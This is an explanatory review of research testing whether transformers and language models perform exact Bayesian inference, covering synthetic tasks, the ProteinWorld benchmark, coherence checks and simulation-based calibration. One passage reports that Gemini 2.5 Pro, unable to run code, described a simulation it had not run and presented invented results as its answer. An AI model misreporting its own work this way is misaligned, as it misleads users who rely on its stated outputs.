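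A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits. This error is very small, but it is thousands of times larger than the rounding noise of single-precision arithmetic, which is around a millionth of a bit. Agarwal and colleagues incorrectly describe the error as smaller than that noise.

However, the task requires little inference. Inputs never repeat within a sequence, so the network can ignore them. It only has to track which outputs have appeared and spread the probability evenly over the rest. This rule gives the exact Bayesian answer here, but it doesn't help when some observations are stronger evidence than others.

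### The forward algorithm

The hidden-state task does require weighing evidence. Its randomly changing states and the symbols they emit form a hidden Markov model. The transition matrix T contains the probability of each new state given the old one, and the emission matrix E contains the probability of each symbol given the state. The forward algorithm computes α_t(s), the probability of state s after t symbols, from the probabilities one step earlier:

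α_t(s) ∝ E(o_t | s) Σ T(s | s′) α_{t−1}(s′).

Here o_t is the latest symbol, the sum runs over the previous states s′, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a burglar is either active in a neighbourhood or not. An active burglar is still active the next night with probability 0.8, and an inactive one becomes active with probability 0.1. A dog barks with probability 0.9 on nights with an active burglar and 0.2 on other nights. If the probability of an active burglar was 0.5 last night, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 tonight, before we know whether the dog barks. If the dog barks, the products are 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 for an active burglar and 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 for an inactive one, so the probability of an active burglar rises to 0.405/0.515 = 0.79. If the dog is silent the next night, the same calculation lowers it to 0.19. The algorithm doesn't need to revisit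 earlier observations, because the current probabilities contain all the relevant information from them.

Agarwal and colleagues used five states and five symbols, and drew every row of both matrices uniformly from all probability distributions. Each sequence began with a ten-token header that encoded the two matrices, followed by 20 symbols, and the network gave its probabilities for the hidden state after each symbol. Their best transformer had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits.

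The description of the header does not make the input fully clear. Two five-by-five matrices contain 50 numbers, so each token presumably stands for a whole row, and it must represent that row very precisely for the error to be so small. The header also omits the initial-state probabilities, which must have been the same in every sequence because the exact posterior depends on them.

As a further check, Agarwal and colleagues relabelled the hidden states at random and found that the error did not change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had drawn all the rows from a symmetric distribution. A relabelled model is therefore another random model of the kind used in training, and any network that does well on those models would pass the check on average.

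### Four architectures

The original version of the study compared transformers with feedforward networks, which have neither attention nor memory. A later version added two recurrent networks, the older LSTM and the newer Mamba, which read a sequence step by step and carry a fixed-size memory forward. In Mamba, the current input controls what the memory keeps. The later version also added a recall task, in which the network reads 64 cue–target pairs and must return the target for one of the cues. Each network had about 2.7 million parameters.

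| Network | Elimination, entropy error (bits) | Hidden states, entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying beliefs through a changing state, and looking up stored items. On their account, the transformer has all three, Mamba has the first two, the LSTM has only the first, and the feedforward network has none. The account fits the table, but they derived it from these same results, with one task per ability, so new tasks would test it better. The LSTM's failure on hidden states is surprising because the forward algorithm is a recurrence. A recurrent network could in principle carry out this calculation, so the result shows only what the LSTM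 learned under this training.

The feedforward network's reported error on elimination, 1.85 bits, is strangely large. A predictor that ignored the context and always gave each output probability 1/20 would have an average error of only 1.11 bits. Yet Agarwal and colleagues describe the network's entropy as nearly flat, as it would be for such a predictor. Some test sequences may have repeated inputs, which could explain the discrepancy. According to the methods section, inputs never repeat, but a figure caption describes the entropy falling to nearly zero when earlier inputs reappear.

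The LSTM does well on elimination without attention, which counts against Agarwal and colleagues' first interpretation of the feedforward failures, that attention is necessary. A feedforward network that sees the whole context could also do the task with a single layer, by heavily penalizing outputs that have already appeared. In the later version, Agarwal and colleagues write in one place that the feedforward network saw the whole context, and in another that it processed each position independently, in which case it could not have eliminated anything. They also concede that stronger designs without attention might narrow the gap.

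In the regression task, a transformer with 857,000 parameters predicted which of 41 intervals the output would fall in. Its KL divergence from the exact predictive distribution was 0.034 nats, against 0.22 for a feedforward network. A normal prediction with the right variance has a divergence of 0.034 nats if its mean is wrong by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That error is noticeable, and it makes the regression result much weaker evidence of exact inference than the results on the other two tasks.

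### Sequences longer than those in training

The forward algorithm repeats the same calculation at every step, so it works on sequences of any length. To test whether their transformer had learned something similar, Agarwal and colleagues trained it on sequences of 20 symbols and tested it on sequences of up to 50. They also trained a variant with no attention in its last two layers. The table gives entropy errors in bits, averaged over all steps of a sequence.

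| Symbols | Transformer | Without late attention | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.00157 | 0.409 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 | – |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 | 0.402 |

They report that the transformer's error grows smoothly, with no jump at the end of the training range, and call this strong evidence that it learned a general recursive procedure. At 50 symbols the error is a fourteenth of the feedforward network's. But it is almost 400 times as large as at 20 symbols, while the forward algorithm's error would not grow.

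The averages also suggest that most of the increase in error comes soon after the training range ends. Each prediction should depend only on the symbols so far, so the first 20 predictions should be as accurate in a long sequence as in a short one. If they are, an average of 0.0125 bits over 30 steps means that steps 21 to 30 must average 0.037 bits, about 500 times the error of the first 20. Steps 31 to 50 must average 0.053 bits. If the error had grown steadily from step 20, the average for steps 31 to 50 would be almost four times the average for steps 21 to 30, but it is only 1.4 times as large.

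A likely reason is that the transformer adds a separately learned vector to each position, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the training length. A jump in error at those positions would be natural, and the error stays lower than might be expected.

Moderate accuracy at 50 steps still would not show that the network updates its beliefs step by step. A nine-layer transformer cannot perform 50 updates in sequence because it has only nine layers to pass information through. It must either combine several steps at once or rely mainly on recent symbols. Relying on recent symbols works well in this task because old evidence fades quickly. In the burglar example, each night's transition multiplies the difference between two beliefs by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and with randomly drawn rows the difference usually shrinks faster. States that rarely change would be a harder test because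 old symbols would still matter.

The variant without late attention shows that accuracy at the training length does not guarantee accuracy on longer sequences. Its error at 20 symbols is 0.00157 bits, which would count as near-exact in most of this literature, but its predictions at 50 symbols are useless. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a model can fit the training length without late attention but needs it for longer sequences. The result also fits the more general argument in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (2025) that training only weakly constrains behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, so Bayesian behaviour need not continue there.

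The 1.79-bit figure is puzzling. If the first 20 predictions remain accurate, the other 30 must have an average error of 2.98 bits. But the entropy of a distribution over five states is between 0 and 2.32 bits, so no error can exceed 2.32 bits. Perhaps the network could also give probability to tokens that are not states, which would allow larger errors. Otherwise, longer sequences must have made the early predictions less accurate too. If that also happened to the full transformer, the estimates of 0.037 and 0.053 bits would not hold.

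### Figures that do not fit together

On the hidden-state task, the study reports an error of 0.000075 bits for a transformer with 2.68 million parameters and 0.049 bits, about 650 times as much, for one with 2.7 million. A note in the May 2026 version addresses the difference by describing the less accurate network as a smaller one, matched in size to the other architectures, and the more accurate one as optimised for the task. By the stated counts, however, the less accurate network is slightly larger.

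The stated parameter count for the accurate network may be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues describe nine layers of width 256 with feedforward blocks of width 1,024. Each layer has about 786,000 parameters, so nine have about 7.1 million. The same calculation for the elimination transformer gives 2.65 million, close to the published 2.67 million. If the accurate network had seven million parameters, the other transformer was indeed smaller, but the feedforward network, with 2.7 million, was too small to be a fair comparison for the accurate one.

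The KL divergences and total variation distances are also inconsistent with each other. The later version gives average KL divergences of 0.00082 and 0.00011 nats for the two tasks, and average total variation distances of 0.027 and 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), and the same limit holds for averages because the square root is concave. The average distances could therefore be at most 0.0202 and 0.0074, but both published values are higher, and the second is more than twice its limit.

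Some authors define total variation without the factor of one half. If Agarwal and colleagues did so, the true distances would be 0.0135 and 0.009, which would resolve the first discrepancy but not the second. If they computed the two measures on different networks or different test sequences, that would explain both discrepancies.

Another problem is that Agarwal and colleagues put the network's distribution first in the divergence, which makes it infinite whenever the network gives any probability to an outcome that the exact posterior excludes. A transformer's output layer gives every token at least a tiny probability, so on the elimination task the divergence should be infinite at every position after the first. To get a finite number, they must have altered the calculation, perhaps by leaving out the excluded outputs, which would make the divergence too small. Such a change can't explain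 the discrepancy on the hidden-state task, where randomly drawn matrices give every state a nonzero probability.

The total variation distances also fit poorly with the smallest entropy error. Suppose the exact probabilities of two states are 0.7 and 0.3, and a network answers 0.718 and 0.282. The total variation distance is 0.018, and the entropy is wrong by 0.023 bits, about 300 times the reported 0.000075. Errors can cancel in the entropy, but they would have to cancel almost perfectly in nearly every prediction. It seems more likely that the distances come from a less accurate network than the one with the smallest entropy error. If correct, the distances show that the probability of any event was wrong by no more than about three percentage points on average. This is good agreement, but a much weaker result than accuracy to a ten-thousandth of a bit.

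Agarwal and colleagues also examined how the networks do the calculation. In a transformer, attention compares a query with a vector for each earlier token, called its key. They argue that the keys in the first layer point in nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps the hypotheses separate. In the elimination network, the average absolute cosine between two keys was 0.052, against a reported 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But independent random directions in that many dimensions average about 0.058, so most of the apparent difference comes from the high reported baseline. In the hidden-state network, the average was 0.061, against 0.050 for random directions in 256 dimensions, so those keys are less perpendicular than random ones. Removing any single layer of the elimination network raised its error more than tenfold. This is firmer evidence that the calculation is spread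 over all the layers, though it does not show what each layer computes.

No independent group appears to have published a replication. A follow-up from July 2026, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh), shares two of its three authors with the original study. It includes a promise to release code for independent tests and gives the correct early entropy steps for the elimination task, which are small.

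### Tasks with an easy exact answer that the networks failed

Dalal and colleagues made the elimination task harder by adding uncertainty about the kind of matching. In their first experiment, the matching of 16 symbols is equally likely to be arbitrary or a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps round at 16. The first pair doesn't favour either hypothesis. A second pair that fits the same rotation has probability 1 under a rotation and 1/15 under an arbitrary matching, so it raises the probability of a rotation from 0.5 to 15/16, or about 0.94. A third pair that fits raises it to 0.995. The exact predictive entropy is then 0.056 bits, compared with 3.70 bits from elimination alone.

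Further experiments used other kinds of matching, mostly with networks of about 2.8 million parameters. In a "swap" matching, the symbols form pairs that map to each other, so if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3. In a "three-cycle" matching, the symbols map to each other in rings of three. For each comparison, the symbols were either fixed numbers or labels whose meaning changed in every sequence. In the rotation task with changing labels, a header gave the order of the symbols, so the exact answer was still computable. The table gives the entropy error in bits.

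| Comparison | Fixed numbers | Changing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps or arbitrary | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Swaps or three-cycles | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Rotation (x + c) or arbitrary | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication (cx) or arbitrary | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Multiplication and addition (ax + b) or arbitrary | 1.11 | – |

In the rotation task, a predictor that eliminated used outputs but never considered rotations would have an average error of 1.27 bits. The network's error with changing labels was 1.28 bits, so it probably learned only the elimination rule. A network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits. When the labels were arbitrary but kept the same meaning throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits, so the difficulty was in using a new assignment of labels each time. One network learned to read the header perfectly, but another that had to read it and then add a number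 was right only 18.6% of the time, where chance is 6.25%.

The failure on ax + b is more striking, because the symbols there were fixed numbers. With 17 symbols there are only 272 such functions, which a computer can check almost instantly. A network with 25 million parameters had an error of 1.12 bits, although the same design had reached 0.008 bits on rotations. Dalal and colleagues concede that they did not try the longer training or the gradual change in the mix of tasks that had helped with rotations, so better training might still succeed. Even so, the results show that the size of the hypothesis space does not predict the network's error, since a problem that is very easy to solve by enumeration can be hard for a trained network.

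Dalal and colleagues also gave the swap task to five language models released in 2024 and 2025. The entropy errors ranged from 0.55 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.07 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.011 for their own small network. They warn that the comparison is rough because they had to estimate the models' probabilities from the five most probable tokens or from 20 samples.

A more basic problem is that the prompt stated only that the function was one-to-one. It did not mention swaps or their prior probability of 1/2. A model that spread its probability evenly over the unused outputs would have followed the prompt correctly and still scored badly. The errors therefore partly measure the difference between the evaluators' prior and whatever prior the models used.

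## Language models on invented worlds with stated probabilities

The prompt that Dalal and colleagues gave to five language models did not mention swaps or their prior probability, so it didn't determine which posterior a model should have reported. An evaluator can avoid this problem by putting the prior and the likelihoods in the prompt:

1. Describe the hypotheses in words, with the prior probability of each and the probability of every observation under each.
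2. Report some observations and ask the model for the probability of each hypothesis.
3. Compute the posterior from the same numbers and measure the distance between the two answers.

The burglary problem would work as such a prompt. The correct answer is 0.526. A model that answers 0.9 has not used the stated numbers, perhaps because burglar alarms in its training text are usually right. Evaluators often invent names and numbers so that a model can't rely on associations like this or on a textbook solution. A general language model sees the problem for the first time in its prompt, unlike the small transformers trained only on inference tasks.

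### Earlier question sets

Early question sets of this kind, such as BLInD by Nafar and colleagues and QUITE by Schrader and colleagues, described Bayesian networks in words. These networks are small enough for variable elimination to give exact answers.

Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) tested a more basic skill in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*. They gave models the frequency of every combination of a few variables' values and asked for the most frequent combination, or for the most frequent value of one variable given the value of another. Llama 3.1 8B found the most frequent combination in 59% of cases when there were 12 combinations and in 21% when there were 54. The larger Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 100% to 97%. Models did much worse when the prompt listed raw observations, because they miscounted. Changing only which label went with which frequency also changed accuracy.

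Newer models do far better. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. They also asked for decisions at nine thresholds, such as whether to act when acting is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.7. They measured regret, which is how much more a decision is expected to lose than the best decision under the true posterior. With no features or one, GPT-5.5 had zero regret at every threshold when it wrote out medium-length reasoning first, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning effort. Regret appeared at three features and grew at five, mainly because the models stated the wrong probabilities.

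Zero regret is a weaker result than zero approximation error. If the exact posterior is 0.68 and a model answers 0.62, both numbers fall below a decision threshold of 0.7, so they lead to the same decision and the regret is zero. The regret at five features overstates the models' errors because the prompt did not say that the outcome depended only on how many features were present. When Sun and colleagues scored the same answers against the frequencies for the exact combination of features, the loss from wrong probabilities fell. Some of the models had apparently assumed a different rule. Raventós and colleagues met the same ambiguity with two possible priors.

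### ProteinWorld

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, removed this ambiguity with ProteinWorld, a generator of fictional laboratories. Each world has eight classes of protein with invented names. Each protein has eight hidden attributes, whose distribution depends on its class, and six experiments reveal information about them. The prompt gives every distribution with its parameters, the prior over classes, and the results so far. The model must assign a probability to each class.

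Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds and ran each world once with each class as the true one, for 40 runs in total. In every run the model chose up to six experiments and stated a new posterior after each result. The main measure was KL(computed ‖ stated), the KL divergence between the computed and stated posteriors. This would be infinite if a model gave a possible class zero probability, so they raised any stated probability below 0.000001 to that value.

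At each step the prompt repeats the original prior and all the results so far. The model doesn't have to carry its previous answer forward, so an early mistake need not affect later answers. The test therefore measures how well a model can redo the calculation from the beginning as the number of results grows.

In the simple version, the attributes are independent and normally distributed, and each experiment reveals one attribute exactly. The likelihood of a result is then the height of a normal curve. In a small published example with four classes and a uniform prior, one experiment reveals a Helix-Torsion Index of −1.4657. The table compares the exact posterior with the answers from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google.

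| Class | Mean | Variance | Likelihood | Exact posterior | Gemma, no reasoning | Gemma, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.784 | 0.430 | 0.354 | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Thalassogen | 1.227 | 0.209 | almost 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Nebulase | 0.943 | 0.808 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.033 |
| Cryovitin | −0.122 | 0.016 | almost 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without reasoning, Gemma ranked the classes correctly but gave Nebulase about eleven times its exact probability. The KL divergence is 0.32 nats and the total variation distance is 0.32.

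### The effect of written reasoning

Filbry and colleagues tested five open models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two sizes of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6) without reasoning, so the models output their probabilities immediately. None of the five matched even the closed-form posterior, and their average KL divergence became large after only a few experiments. The newer models often found the most probable class but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

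These errors also made the models slower to identify the protein. By the end of the runs, a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments and updated exactly gave the true class at least 30 percentage points more probability than any of the models did.

The two Gemma models and Qwen 3.6 can also write out intermediate steps before answering. With this reasoning switched on, their average KL divergence stayed close to zero however many experiments they had run, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the Bayesian program did. In the four-class example, Gemma listed the means and variances, calculated each density to several decimal places, and normalised.

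The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut short when a model used up its reasoning budget. The models also spent thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers. These results are good evidence that current models can apply Bayes' rule when the prompt contains everything they need. However, Filbry and colleagues published the averages as graphs, so they give no exact figure for "close to zero".

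### A likelihood without a formula

In the hard version, attributes depend on one another through squares and hyperbolic tangents, and each experiment returns a noisy function of at least two attributes. To get the likelihood of a result y under a class θ, one must average over all the attribute values a that a protein of that class might have:

p(y | θ) = ∫ p(y | a) p(a | θ) da.

This integral has no closed form, so Filbry and colleagues estimated it by averaging p(y | a) over 30,000 random sets of attributes for each class. The reference posterior in their comparison is therefore itself a numerical estimate.

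Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025 and has since replaced, is the only model with reported results on the hard version's full set of runs. In a published example with four classes and two experiments, it set up the problem correctly, wrote that the integral had no closed form, and named random sampling as the right method. It could not run code, but it described a simulation anyway and presented its answer as the result. The table gives this answer and two others. The last two rows follow from the published probabilities.

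| Class | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| KL divergence (nats) | – | 1.07 | 4.9 | 0.001 |
| Total variation distance | – | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

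With reasoning only, Gemini assigned 85% probability to a class that should have had 26%. This error is worrying because someone who read only the reasoning would find a correct method followed by made-up results. Not every model did this. Gemma 4 31B stated that it could not run code and went straight to a rough calculation by hand.

When instructed not to simulate, Gemini reasoned from the typical attribute values of each class. It gave Luminase and Somatoplexin zero probability because their first attribute is usually negative, which makes the second result unlikely. This reasoning ignored the spread around the typical values. The two classes have a combined probability of 0.42 in the reference posterior.

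Gemini's answer without simulation has a smaller total variation distance than its answer with simulation, but a KL divergence more than four times as large. Most of that divergence comes from the two zeros, and its size depends on the minimum probability that Filbry and colleagues chose. With a minimum of 0.001, it would be 2.0 nats instead of 4.9. The average divergences on the hard version are therefore difficult to interpret when a model gives many zeros.

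With access to Python, Gemini wrote a program that drew a million sets of attributes for each class. Gemini's average KL divergence over the runs fell close to zero, and it identified the proteins as well as the Bayesian program did. Because the Python program did the numerical work, this result shows that Gemini could translate a description into a correct simulation, but not that it could approximate such a posterior by itself.

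### How good the reference is

The reference posterior for the hard version may be wrong because Filbry and colleagues estimate the likelihood of each experiment's result separately and multiply the estimates. This is correct only if the results are independent given the class, and two experiments on the same protein may depend on the same hidden attribute.

Suppose an attribute is high in half of class A proteins and in 70% of class B proteins, and two noiseless measurements of it both come out high. The second measurement adds no information, so with equal priors the probability of class A is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7) = 0.42. Treating the measurements as independent and multiplying their likelihoods gives 0.25/(0.25 + 0.49) = 0.34. The same error occurred in loopy belief propagation, which counted one call to the police as two independent pieces of evidence.

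Gemini's program instead multiplied the likelihoods for each simulated protein and then averaged the products. This is correct if all the results come from one protein, as the prompt implies by stating that the user "has found a protein". The reference's method would be correct if the simulator drew new attributes for every experiment. In the four-class example, numerical integration gives Chronocortin a probability of 0.36 by the reference's method and about 0.39 by Gemini's.

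Gemini's answer of 0.372 matches neither. Filbry and colleagues attribute its distance from the reference to sampling noise, but with so many samples the noise should change each probability by only about 0.002, and the two answers for Luminase differ by 0.014. All these differences are small compared with Gemini's errors without Python, but they make "close to zero" less precise on the hard version, especially after six experiments that may share several attributes.

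Filbry and colleagues call these posteriors "analytically intractable", meaning only that no formula exists for them. The problem is easy in the complexity-theory sense because there are only eight classes to compare, and the error of a simulated average falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, however many attributes there are. Thirty thousand samples are enough because the observed results are not extremely rare under the plausible classes. In the intractable case from the hardness theorems, where evidence might fit one sample in 10^18, neither Gemini's program nor the reference would have worked. The question of transfer, discussed later, includes whether success on the hard version is any evidence about such queries.

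### Coherence within and across conversations

A list of numbers is a posterior only if it obeys the rules of probability. Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models' stated probabilities do so by using Dutch books, sets of bets that each look fair by someone's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.35 that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and 0.88 that it would not. Someone who bought a bet on each outcome at those prices would pay 1.23 and receive 1.

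They used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules:

- an event and its opposite must have probabilities that sum to 1;
- a stricter condition can't be more probable than a looser one;
- two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

When the questions in a scenario came in separate conversations, Gemini, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios, with few exceptions. When they all came in one conversation, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of the 30.

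The improvement is real but easy to achieve. A model that answers 0.35 to the first question only has to subtract that from 1 to answer the second, and 0.35 may still be a poor estimate. The violations across conversations are also less serious than they sound. Filbry and colleagues counted any difference at all and sampled the answers with some randomness, so even identical questions could produce a "violation". Repeating each question would have shown how often this happens. One of the supposedly equivalent pairs also isn't equivalent, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

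For ProteinWorld, only coherence within one conversation matters, since each prompt contains the whole problem. A system that answers related questions in many separate conversations would need another way to keep its probabilities consistent.

### References built from a model's own judgements

For most real questions, nobody can state the correct likelihoods. An evaluator can still prompt the model for its prior and likelihoods, combine them by Bayes' rule, and compare the result with the posterior the model outputs directly. This measures internal consistency, so a model whose likelihoods are all wrong can pass.

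Filbry and colleagues tested a language model on the game of 20 Questions, using 40 target animals. After every answer, they asked the model how probable it was that each animal fitted all the answers so far, and rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1. For the reference, they asked the model separately how probable each answer would be for each animal, and multiplied the probabilities for each animal together.

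Suppose a model assigns each of three answers a probability of 0.95 if the animal is an otter, and probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 if it is a bear. The products are 0.857 and 0.216, so the reference probability of the otter is 0.857/(0.857 + 0.216) = 0.80. If the same model assigns all three answers together a probability of 0.9 for the otter and 0.5 for the bear, its posterior for the otter is 0.9/1.4 = 0.64.

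The results resembled those on ProteinWorld. Without reasoning, the models' posteriors soon diverged from the reference. Reasoning reduced the divergence for all three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

This reference also relies on multiplying probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a uakari, a South American monkey, ever swims. If the answers to "Does it swim?" and "Does it ever enter deep water?" are both yes, a coherent probability that the uakari fits both is close to 0.5, because the two answers nearly always match. The reference multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gets 0.25, so even a perfectly consistent model would have a measured error. ProteinWorld's simple version is the better test of Bayesian updating because its reference doesn't depend on the model's answers.

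Filbry and colleagues also compared two ways of playing the game. BED-LLM, an earlier system, uses the model only to estimate the probability of each answer given each animal, and does all the updating in ordinary code. Reasoning models given a single prompt describing the whole procedure identified the animals about as often as BED-LLM did. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the external code may no longer be necessary. That may be right for playing the game, but the comparison doesn't measure how accurate the models' probabilities were, because the single prompt requested only the next question, not a posterior.

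Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied consistency more broadly. They compared several ways of having a model incorporate evidence and measured how far each update departed from Bayes' rule. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian computation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' own probabilities describe the world badly.

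When a model's likelihoods are wrong, departing from Bayes' rule can bring its answer closer to the correct posterior. Suppose the prior probability of a burglary is 0.1, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a burglary and 0.1 if there is not. Once the alarm sounds, the correct posterior is 0.5. A model that overestimates the alarm's reliability might put the two likelihoods at 0.999 and 0.001. Exact updating from those numbers gives 0.99, so a model that answered 0.6 would be inconsistent with its own likelihoods but much closer to the correct posterior. Checking a model's consistency is therefore a poor substitute for comparing its answers with the exact posterior, and making the model more consistent could make its answers worse.

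*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) found that language models updated so badly that their priors were often better than their posteriors, even though the posteriors used extra information.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, among models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable models were more consistent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), however, measured the correlation between a model's updates and the Bayesian ones in games with hidden information, and found that it weakened over long interactions. ProteinWorld would not reveal such a decline, because it gives at most six results and restates the full problem each time.

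### Training models towards Bayesian answers

Researchers can also train a model to imitate a Bayesian program, instead of giving it time to reason or a programming tool. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this with a flight-booking task. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later analysed the resulting models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*.

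In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price. The user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and prefers the flight with the highest weighted sum. There are 5^4 = 625 sets of weights, or 624 excluding the one where every weight is zero, so a program can score all of them and compute the posterior exactly. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that this program recommended the right flight 81% of the time, more often than the people and the language models not trained on the task.

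Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another on the users' true choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that, for Gemma 2 9B, the copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program in 84% of cases, and the copy trained on true choices agreed in 69%. The original model's agreement was near the chance level of one third.

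Training on correct answers works less well partly because a true choice often depends on preferences that the conversation has not yet revealed, which makes it a noisier guide to what the assistant should infer. Some of the gap may also come from how performance is measured. With enough data, a model trained on true choices would learn to recommend the flight most likely to be the user's favourite, while the program recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the user slightly prefers flight 1 and a 0.4 probability that they strongly prefer flight 2. Flight 1 is the most likely favourite, but the program recommends flight 2. A model that recommended flight 1 would count as wrong even if its posterior were exact.

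Agreement on recommendations is also only indirect evidence about the posterior. The utility is a weighted sum, so its expected value depends only on the average of each weight under the posterior. Very different posteriors can have the same averages and lead to the same recommendation.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore also trained linear classifiers to estimate the models' beliefs about the weights from their internal activations. After four rounds, the KL divergence from the program's posterior was 0.25 for the model trained on the program's recommendations and 0.40 for the one trained on true choices. The model trained on recommendations still failed to match the program's recommendation in about one case in six, although ordinary code solves this 624-hypothesis problem exactly.

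Sun and colleagues also trained models with rewards for accurate probabilities, good decisions, or both. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities but did not always improve the decisions. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions, but the stated probabilities did not improve correspondingly. A model's good decisions are therefore not a reliable sign that its posterior is accurate.

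## Checks for problems whose exact posterior cannot be computed

For most practical problems, such as the 44 medical cases that were too large for QUICKSCORE, evaluators have no exact posterior to compare a system's output with. They can still test the system, because simulating data from a model is usually easy even when inference is hard.

### One exact draw from every simulation

Draw a parameter θ from the prior, then simulate data y from the likelihood with that parameter. However hard the posterior given y is to compute, θ is one exact draw from it. This follows from the identity

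p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(y) p(θ | y).

The left side describes the simulation, and the right side describes drawing a dataset first and then a parameter from that dataset's exact posterior. Since the two sides are equal, both procedures produce the same pairs with the same frequencies. In a simulation of a million nights in the burglary example, the alarm sounds on about 190,000 nights, and there is a burglary on about 100,000 of those, or 52.6%, which is the exact posterior.

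Each simulated dataset comes with only one exact draw from the posterior, because simulating again produces different data. The evaluator also can't choose the data, so the simulations may never produce very improbable evidence, such as the 60-variable formula with one solution being true.

### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, built a general test on this fact:

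1. Draw θ from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
2. Run the system on the dataset and take L draws from its posterior.
3. Count how many of the L draws are smaller than θ. This count is the rank of θ, a number from 0 to L.
4. Repeat for N datasets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the system is exact, θ and the L draws all come from the same distribution, so θ is equally likely to fall in any of the L + 1 positions among the draws. The histogram should be flat, apart from random variation.

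The shape of the histogram indicates what kind of error the system makes. The table gives the share of ranks in the lowest and highest tenths when the exact posteriors are normal and the system makes the same error on every dataset.

| System's posterior | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth | Shape of histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation twice the correct one | 0.5% | 0.5% | ∩ |
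| Standard deviation half the correct one | 26% | 26% | ∪ |
| Mean one standard deviation too low | 1% | 39% | Rising to the right |

MCMC samplers can also produce spikes at both ends of the histogram, because successive draws are correlated and tend to fall on the same side of θ. Talts and colleagues remove most of this effect by keeping only draws that are far apart in the chain.

A simpler test would choose one true parameter, simulate data from it and see whether the system recovers it. Talts and colleagues show why this is unreliable, using a prior of N(0, 1) and one observation with noise variance 1. They confuse variances with standard deviations in their numbers, but the argument works with slightly more extreme data. Suppose the true value is 0 and the observation is 3. The exact posterior has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71, so the true value is 2.1 standard deviations from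 the mean and the correct program appears to fail. A faulty program that sets both the prior and noise variances to 10 gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.24. The true value is then less than one standard deviation away, so the faulty program appears to pass.

In the experiments, the histograms revealed several known kinds of error. One program used a much narrower prior than the simulations did, and its histogram had a clear ∪ shape. A widely used variational method was badly wrong about the slope in a simple linear regression. A sampler for a hierarchical model of eight schools was biased with one form of the model but showed no problem with an equivalent form.

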